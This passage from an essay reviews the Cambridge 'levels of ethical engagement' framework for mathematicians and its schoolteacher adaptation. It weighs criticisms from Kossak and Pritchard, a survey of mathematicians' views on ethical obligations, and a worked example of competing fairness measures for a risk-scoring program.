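| −1 | Obstruct efforts to address ethics | Silence pupils or colleagues who raise it | "Stop asking silly questions and focus on the real mathematics." | Encouragement to put classmates off the subject |
| 0 | See no ethics in mathematics | See none in mathematics education either | "Mathematics is just the tool." | A belief that mathematics is neutral and harmless |
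| 1 | Realise that there are ethical issues | Notice the issues but mostly stay silent | Mentioning an article about mathematicians in a scandal | Little or no discussion |
| 2 | Speak out to other mathematicians | Design or adopt lessons on ethical issues | Setting a project on the ethics of a piece of mathematical work | Some discussion, of varying quality |
| 3 | Take a seat at the tables of power | Pose dilemmas thoughtfully and promote the subject beyond their classroom | Joining a group that is adding ethics to the curriculum | Rich, structured discussion in a safe setting |
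| 4 | Call out the bad mathematics of others | Challenge bad data, policies and teaching | Writing to a publisher about problematic textbook exercises | Mathematics as a tool for justice and belonging |

The last column changes what the levels mean. The original levels describe a mathematician's own conduct, while the teaching levels also describe what that conduct does for someone else, so some actions move to a different level. A mathematician who adjusts her own work is at Level 1, but a teacher who adjusts his own lessons is at Level 2, because a teacher who notices a problem and stays silent does almost nothing for the pupils. Teachers can also go some way towards Level 3 by handling dilemmas better in their own classroom. This version is therefore closer to a scale of how much ethics pupils get to learn, and does not fit well with Chiodo's later idea that the levels measure distance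 from one's own work.

Level −1 describes the dismissive colleagues in the 2019 article. Rycroft-Smith and colleagues accept that such teachers may mean no harm and may only be repeating what others taught them. One remark they give as an example is that such lessons "belong in other subjects, not in mathematics". A teacher could sincerely believe this and be willing to argue for it, so the level makes most sense if it applies to silencing people and not to holding that opinion. Rycroft-Smith and colleagues report meeting many more people at Level 0 than at Level −1, and tell teachers who feel alone at Level 1 that they can find an ally by asking just a handful of colleagues.

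They advise teachers to use the framework as a map to find where they are, and write that "ethics are not video games", in which everyone tries to reach the top level as fast as possible. Teachers at the lower levels can start by leaving out a textbook problem they consider unethical, setting aside an hour for a project, or asking a philosophy or religion teacher for help. This advice is slightly at odds with the last column, since pupils clearly get more from a teacher at Level 3 than from one at Level 1.

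### Use elsewhere, and evidence of effects

Few people outside the Cambridge group seem to have taught the levels. Rehan Shah of Queen Mary University of London presented them to educators, along with the oil-pipe exercise, in an undated set of slides titled *Teaching Ethics in Mathematics? You Must be Joking!* But Shah collaborates with the group and co-wrote the collection of exercises. That collection also refers to a course at ETH Zurich and a mini-seminar by Allison Miller, but doesn't indicate that either uses the levels.

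No one appears to have published an evaluation of how learning the levels affects students or teachers. Rycroft-Smith and colleagues imagined their classroom examples instead of collecting them from lessons, and they ask other researchers to "test this framework to destruction". To test it usefully, researchers would have to follow people into their jobs or classrooms, because the higher levels are about actions, and answers given at the end of a lecture only show what people think.

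## What do critics say, and how well do their objections hold?

Most published praise has been for the wider Ethics in Mathematics project. The most detailed criticism comes from Kossak and from David Pritchard (2026), in *Mathematics and Ethics*. They object to both the levels and the view of mathematicians behind them.

### Praise for the project, and a gap in the levels

Michael Pearson, writing as executive director of the Mathematical Association of America in *The Critical Study of Ethics in Mathematics*, said that mathematicians as a whole behave quite ethically. But he thought that people had long seen mathematics itself as far removed from questions of good and evil. He cited the SIAM News article for a more direct account of mathematicians' responsibility, and highlighted its advice to call out unethical uses of mathematics and to help public officials make decisions. These correspond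 to Levels 4 and 3 respectively, although Pearson does not mention the numbers. The European Mathematical Society's newsletter also published an article from the project in December 2019, but it was Chiodo and Clifton's case for why mathematicians need ethics, not an account of the levels.

*Situating "Ethics in Mathematics" as a Philosophy of Mathematics Ethics Education* quotes Paul Ernest calling the Cambridge project a "valuable and exemplary first attempt" to make up for the neglect of ethics in mathematics. Ernest accepted the lack of ethical theory in an undergraduate course, but noted that the organisers rely on common sense to recognise harmful applications. This leaves a gap at Level 4, where mathematicians must judge whose mathematics is bad.

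Müller (2026), in *The Ethical Turn in Mathematics Education*, finds a similar gap in the version for schoolteachers, which he helped to write. He compares this version with Ernest's account of five groups in the debate over the British mathematics curriculum of the 1980s and 1990s, each with its own idea of what is ethical. The levels describe how deeply people engage with ethics, but not which values they bring to it. What "industrial trainers" consider ethical mathematics may not satisfy "progressive educators", so Müller calls the levels "underspecified".

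In *The Tool/Weapon Duality of Mathematics*, Keith Devlin describes joining a research project for the US National Security Agency after the attacks of September 2001, then using essentially the same mathematics to process drone video for the Navy. In a later project for the Army, he aimed to save the lives of soldiers and civilians, but he recognised that the overall project involved killing people. He thought this through and took the work. He would probably be at Level 1 in the framework, because he examined the ethics of his work. A mathematician who publicly condemned the same work would be at Level 4, regardless of which of them was right.

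Devlin took his title from Borovik's *The Tool/Weapon Duality of Mathematics* (2026), a manifesto on the moral choices that mathematicians face. Devlin quotes Borovik's statement that mathematics "was born as a weapon of subjugation and tyrannic control". Borovik had commented on the Cambridge project in a related 2025 article, and his remarks led Kossak to read the 2018 paper.

### Kossak's objections

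Kossak, who places himself at Level 0, says he cares about ethical conduct in private and professional life but thinks general ethics covers any issue that mathematics raises. In his view, ethical behaviour takes its meaning from the wider society, not from a particular profession.

He may well be right about ethical principles, but it doesn't follow that mathematicians need no training of their own. In the Sally Clark trial, general ethics was enough to establish that a witness should not mislead a jury, but someone had to know that squaring 1/8,543 assumes independence to see that Meadow's figure was misleading. In the Primer, Chiodo also describes a "faux choice", in which a mathematician turns down a harmful project for a good one, but the tools she develops may be directly usable in the project she refused. She needs mathematical knowledge, as well as the intention to avoid harm, to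 notice this.

Kossak's objection is stronger against the wording of the 2018 paper, where Level 1 means realising that there are ethical issues "inherent in mathematics". A mathematician could check every dataset and question every funder without believing that. Kossak's own case also shows a problem with Level 0, which covers both people who see no ethics in mathematics and people who hold someone else responsible. He thinks mathematics has no *special* ethics, but he doesn't say mathematicians are free of responsibility. The framework still puts him at the same level as the mathematician who would have published a code-breaking algorithm and blamed the users of RSA. He would not belong there if Level 0 meant only denying responsibility.

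#### The picture of the typical mathematician

Kossak calls Chiodo and Bursill-Hall's portrait of the typical mathematician "cartoonish and false". He began studying at the University of Warsaw in 1972 and got to know many of the professors through oral exams, but he cannot remember any who fitted the description. The mathematics department was a centre of opposition to the communist government, and the secret police planted informants there who posed as students.

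One of his teachers, the logician Janusz Onyszkiewicz, helped found a regional branch of the Solidarity trade union and spent a year interned after the government imposed martial law in 1981. He became Solidarity's spokesman, took part in the 1989 talks that led to democracy, and later served twice as defence minister. Another teacher, Andrzej Zarach, could not get an academic job in Warsaw because of his political activity. He helped found a Solidarity branch in Wrocław and later organised an underground electronic information service.

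These examples count against the claim that mathematicians avoid controversy and are uncomfortable in committee rooms. They are much weaker evidence about whether mathematicians consider the uses of their own work, since someone like Onyszkiewicz could oppose martial law without considering how mathematical logic might be used.

Kossak's best evidence on that point is a logic conference in Uldum, Denmark, in 1971, 45 years before the Cambridge course began. Its organisers, including Onyszkiewicz, set it up to protest against a NATO-funded conference in Cambridge. They were asking who pays for mathematics and why, which Chiodo lists as a Level 1 question. The proceedings included an essay by Alexandre Grothendieck, one of the leading mathematicians of the 20th century, and a paper on NATO by George Wilmers, who had taught Kossak.

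None of this refutes a claim about *most* mathematicians. Kossak accepts that people like these may be a minority, but he replies that they shape the attitudes of others.

#### Role models and courses

Kossak also believes that people learn ethics by watching others, not by taking courses. He gives the example of Martin Heidegger, a major philosopher who joined the Nazi Party. This one case shows that study does not guarantee good conduct, but it does not show that study never helps.

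The two ways of learning can overlap. At the 1983 International Congress of Mathematicians in Warsaw, which had been delayed a year by martial law, Ronald Graham and other foreign visitors used their lectures to express support for Solidarity. Kossak says they gave the Polish mathematicians "a good lecture in ethics". The Cambridge student society also invited speakers such as Snowden, Binney and the cryptographer Martin Hellman. But students see their own lecturers every week, much more often than any guest speaker, so Kossak may be right that the lecturers' example matters more.

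#### When mathematicians disagree

Kossak's last objection concerns Levels 3 and 4. He asks whose competence people should trust if one side in a policy debate brings in a mathematician who supports an idea and the other side brings in one who opposes it.

This is a serious difficulty, because some disputes between mathematicians are not about mathematics. Suppose that a computer program labels offenders as high or low risk, with these results for two groups of 100 people (invented figures):

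| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high-risk | 50 | 10 |
| High-risk people who reoffend | 40 (80%) | 8 (80%) |
| Labelled low-risk | 50 | 90 |
| Low-risk people who reoffend | 10 (20%) | 18 (20%) |
| Share of non-reoffenders labelled high-risk | 10 of 50 (20%) | 2 of 74 (3%) |

One mathematician could tell a parliamentary committee that the program is fair because each label means the same in both groups. Another could call it unfair because people in group A who will never reoffend are about seven times as likely as their counterparts in the other group to get the high-risk label. Both would have the arithmetic right, and the committee would have to decide which kind of fairness it wants. This is a reason for mathematicians at Level 3 to explain which part of a dispute is mathematical, but not to stay away.

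Kossak recommends a rule from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota: "Never wash your dirty linen in public." Rota was warning mathematicians not to belittle each other's fields and talents in front of other departments, which would use it against them. If mathematicians applied the rule to harmful mathematics, they would protect their profession but hurt the public.

Kossak does agree that mathematicians have trouble explaining their work. He thinks this is partly because their listeners know so little mathematics, and he would put more effort into general mathematics education, which he says the 2018 paper never mentions. Neither Chiodo nor Müller appears to have answered him in print.

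### Pritchard's objections

Pritchard, who teaches the subject himself, has led workshops on professional issues for research students since 2015, with about 170 participants, and spoke at the first Ethics in Mathematics conference. He warns against a "deficit model" of ethical engagement, the assumption that mathematicians would rise to a higher level if they knew more history, sociology or philosophy. He borrows the term from science communication, and refers to both the 2018 paper and Kossak when discussing it. He accepts that the assumption is sometimes correct, but thinks it can backfire when advocates of ethics ignore how mathematicians already see their subject.

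People who teach ethics in mathematics risk losing trust, because they tend to be on the edge of the mathematical community and colleagues resent being scolded by people who seem to be onlookers. Pritchard says that exercises that expose a lack of ethical awareness can be valuable, but cause immediate resentment if teachers use them heavy-handedly. The oil-pipe exercise carries this risk because it works by letting students overlook the surroundings.

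#### Resistance that comes from values

Pritchard also explains resistance differently, arguing that many mathematicians who resist feel strongly that mathematics has its own values and suspect others of covertly introducing opposing ones. He finds this especially common among those who have lived under totalitarian regimes. Kossak's background fits this explanation, but his argument does not quite fit it, because he admires politically active mathematicians.

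The number theorist G. H. Hardy shows that a belief that mathematics is harmless can come from ethical concern. In *Vassar Lecture*, Michael Harris quotes Hardy's bitter 1915 remark that a science is called useful if it increases inequalities of wealth or promotes the destruction of human life. Five years later, Hardy called mathematics "a perfectly harmless and innocent occupation". Chiodo and Bursill-Hall might put him at Level 0 for that, but he opposed militarism and cared a great deal about what people did with science.

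According to Müller's 2022 article, resistance of this kind appeared even at the second Ethics in Mathematics conference, in 2019. The philosopher Colin Rittberg used the case of Olivia Caramello to discuss "epistemic injustice", or wronging someone in their capacity as a knower. Her paper was at first rejected because its result was supposedly "common knowledge" among a few experts, although nobody had published a proof. Some participants who knew the case left before Rittberg began. They had chosen to attend a conference on ethics, so they were hardly at Level 0, but they apparently objected to this way of applying ethics to mathematics.

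Pritchard would start from the way people already think of mathematics, for example as a technology, an art form or a game. Someone who sees it as an art may call it value-free but still feel a duty to defend its standards of beauty. That duty is already an ethical commitment, and a teacher can then ask whether the community should tolerate a brilliant mathematician who bullies colleagues.

Pritchard suggests an argument from the finance scholar Timothy Johnson for financial mathematicians who dislike the politics in much writing on ethics. Johnson argues that money depends on norms such as sincerity and reciprocity, and that people violate those norms when they use mathematics to make confident predictions about an uncertain world. His argument starts from the values of finance, but its conclusion is close to Chiodo and Clifton's criticism of the models behind the 2007–08 crisis.

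With this approach, a teacher could win the trust of a class but never discuss the harm that mathematics does outside the profession. Many of the conversations Pritchard describes are about credit, bullying or who gets to be a mathematician, the "intrinsic" issues that the four levels leave aside.

#### Do numbered levels invite grading?

Pritchard concludes that grading mathematicians' ethical engagement may be appealing but will "move nothing forward". Chiodo writes in the Primer, which came out nine months later, that the levels are not a ranking of ethical goodness. But even people close to the project have treated them as steps to move up. Müller writes in a 2022 article that students in the seminars "are supposed to level up in their ethical awareness and actions". The version for teachers places those who obstruct the subject below zero.

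The problem is mainly with Level 0. Chiodo could rename Levels 1 to 4 after the people a mathematician deals with (roughly herself, her colleagues, decision-makers and the public) and lose very little. Level 0 is harder to rename neutrally because it describes what a person fails to see or accept. The SIAM News article starts at Level 1, which largely avoids this difficulty.

Pritchard's criticism also seems to apply less to the Cambridge teaching than to the 2018 paper. According to Müller's 2022 article, one suggestion within the project was to discuss ethics using a student's own definition of pure mathematics, even if that definition might be misleading. This is close to what Pritchard recommends. He bases his claim that a deficit model harms trust on his experience, and no one seems to have measured the effect.

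### Are most mathematicians at Level 0?

Chiodo and Bursill-Hall's claim that most mathematicians think at Level 0 also rests on personal experience. A participant in the 2019 conference agrees in the blog post *Mathematician, heal thyself* (2019), writing that mathematicians "don't really want to face up to ethical issues". Pritchard, however, has not met the widespread resistance that papers on the subject often describe. These accounts draw on different groups, with Chiodo's stories coming largely from undergraduates at optional lectures, Pritchard's from research students in workshops, and Kossak's from logicians in communist Poland and colleagues in New York.

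In 2022, Müller found studies of ethical understanding among high-school students and university students not majoring in mathematics, but none among mathematicians.

The closest thing since then to a study of mathematicians themselves comes from Tractenberg, Piercey and Buell (2024), in *Defining "Ethical Mathematical Practice" Through Engagement with Discipline-Adjacent Practice Standards*. They ran an online survey in 2021 and advertised it through American mathematical societies. The 142 respondents read 52 statements about what "the ethical mathematics practitioner" does, most of them adapted from codes for statisticians and computing professionals. They answered "yes" if they considered the behaviour an ethical obligation. The results included:

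| The ethical mathematics practitioner… | "Yes" |
|---|---|
| Discloses and manages conflicts of interest | 100% |
| Avoids plagiarism | 99.1% |
| Exposes incompetent or corrupt mathematical practice (for leaders and teachers) | 89.0% |
| Tries to ensure that data, methods and applications do not create or perpetuate social bias | 84.8% |
| Encourages others to recognise that mathematics has a social context (for leaders and teachers) | 65.3% |
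| Recognises the social and cultural context of mathematics and contributes to society | 56.1% |

The last two statements come closest to testing whether someone is at Level 0. One includes the claim that nobody practises mathematics "in value-free isolation", a phrase that also appears in the SIAM News article. Of the 114 people who responded to the other, 64 answered "yes". The remaining 50 were not necessarily at Level 0, because "no" could also mean that the statement was relevant but not an obligation. That statement also included a call for practitioners to contribute to human well-being, which a person might admire without considering it a duty.

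Other answers fit Level 0 less well. More than four in five respondents accepted a duty to avoid social bias, which concerns the effects of mathematics on other people as well as conduct within the profession. In comments on ten of the 52 statements, some respondents objected that the statement does not apply to pure mathematics, but seven of those ten still had the support of more than 80% of respondents.

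Tractenberg and colleagues take the results as evidence that mathematicians accept far more ethical obligations than their societies' codes contain, but acknowledge that the sample was not representative. People who volunteer for a 30-minute survey on ethics probably care more about the subject than their colleagues do. The survey therefore suggests that most respondents were not at Level 0, but it cannot show whether the same is true of most mathematicians.

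The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) asks mathematicians to evaluate the ethical consequences of their research and, if necessary, to withdraw from harmful work. This is very close to Level 1, but the declaration doesn't show how many mathematicians already do this.
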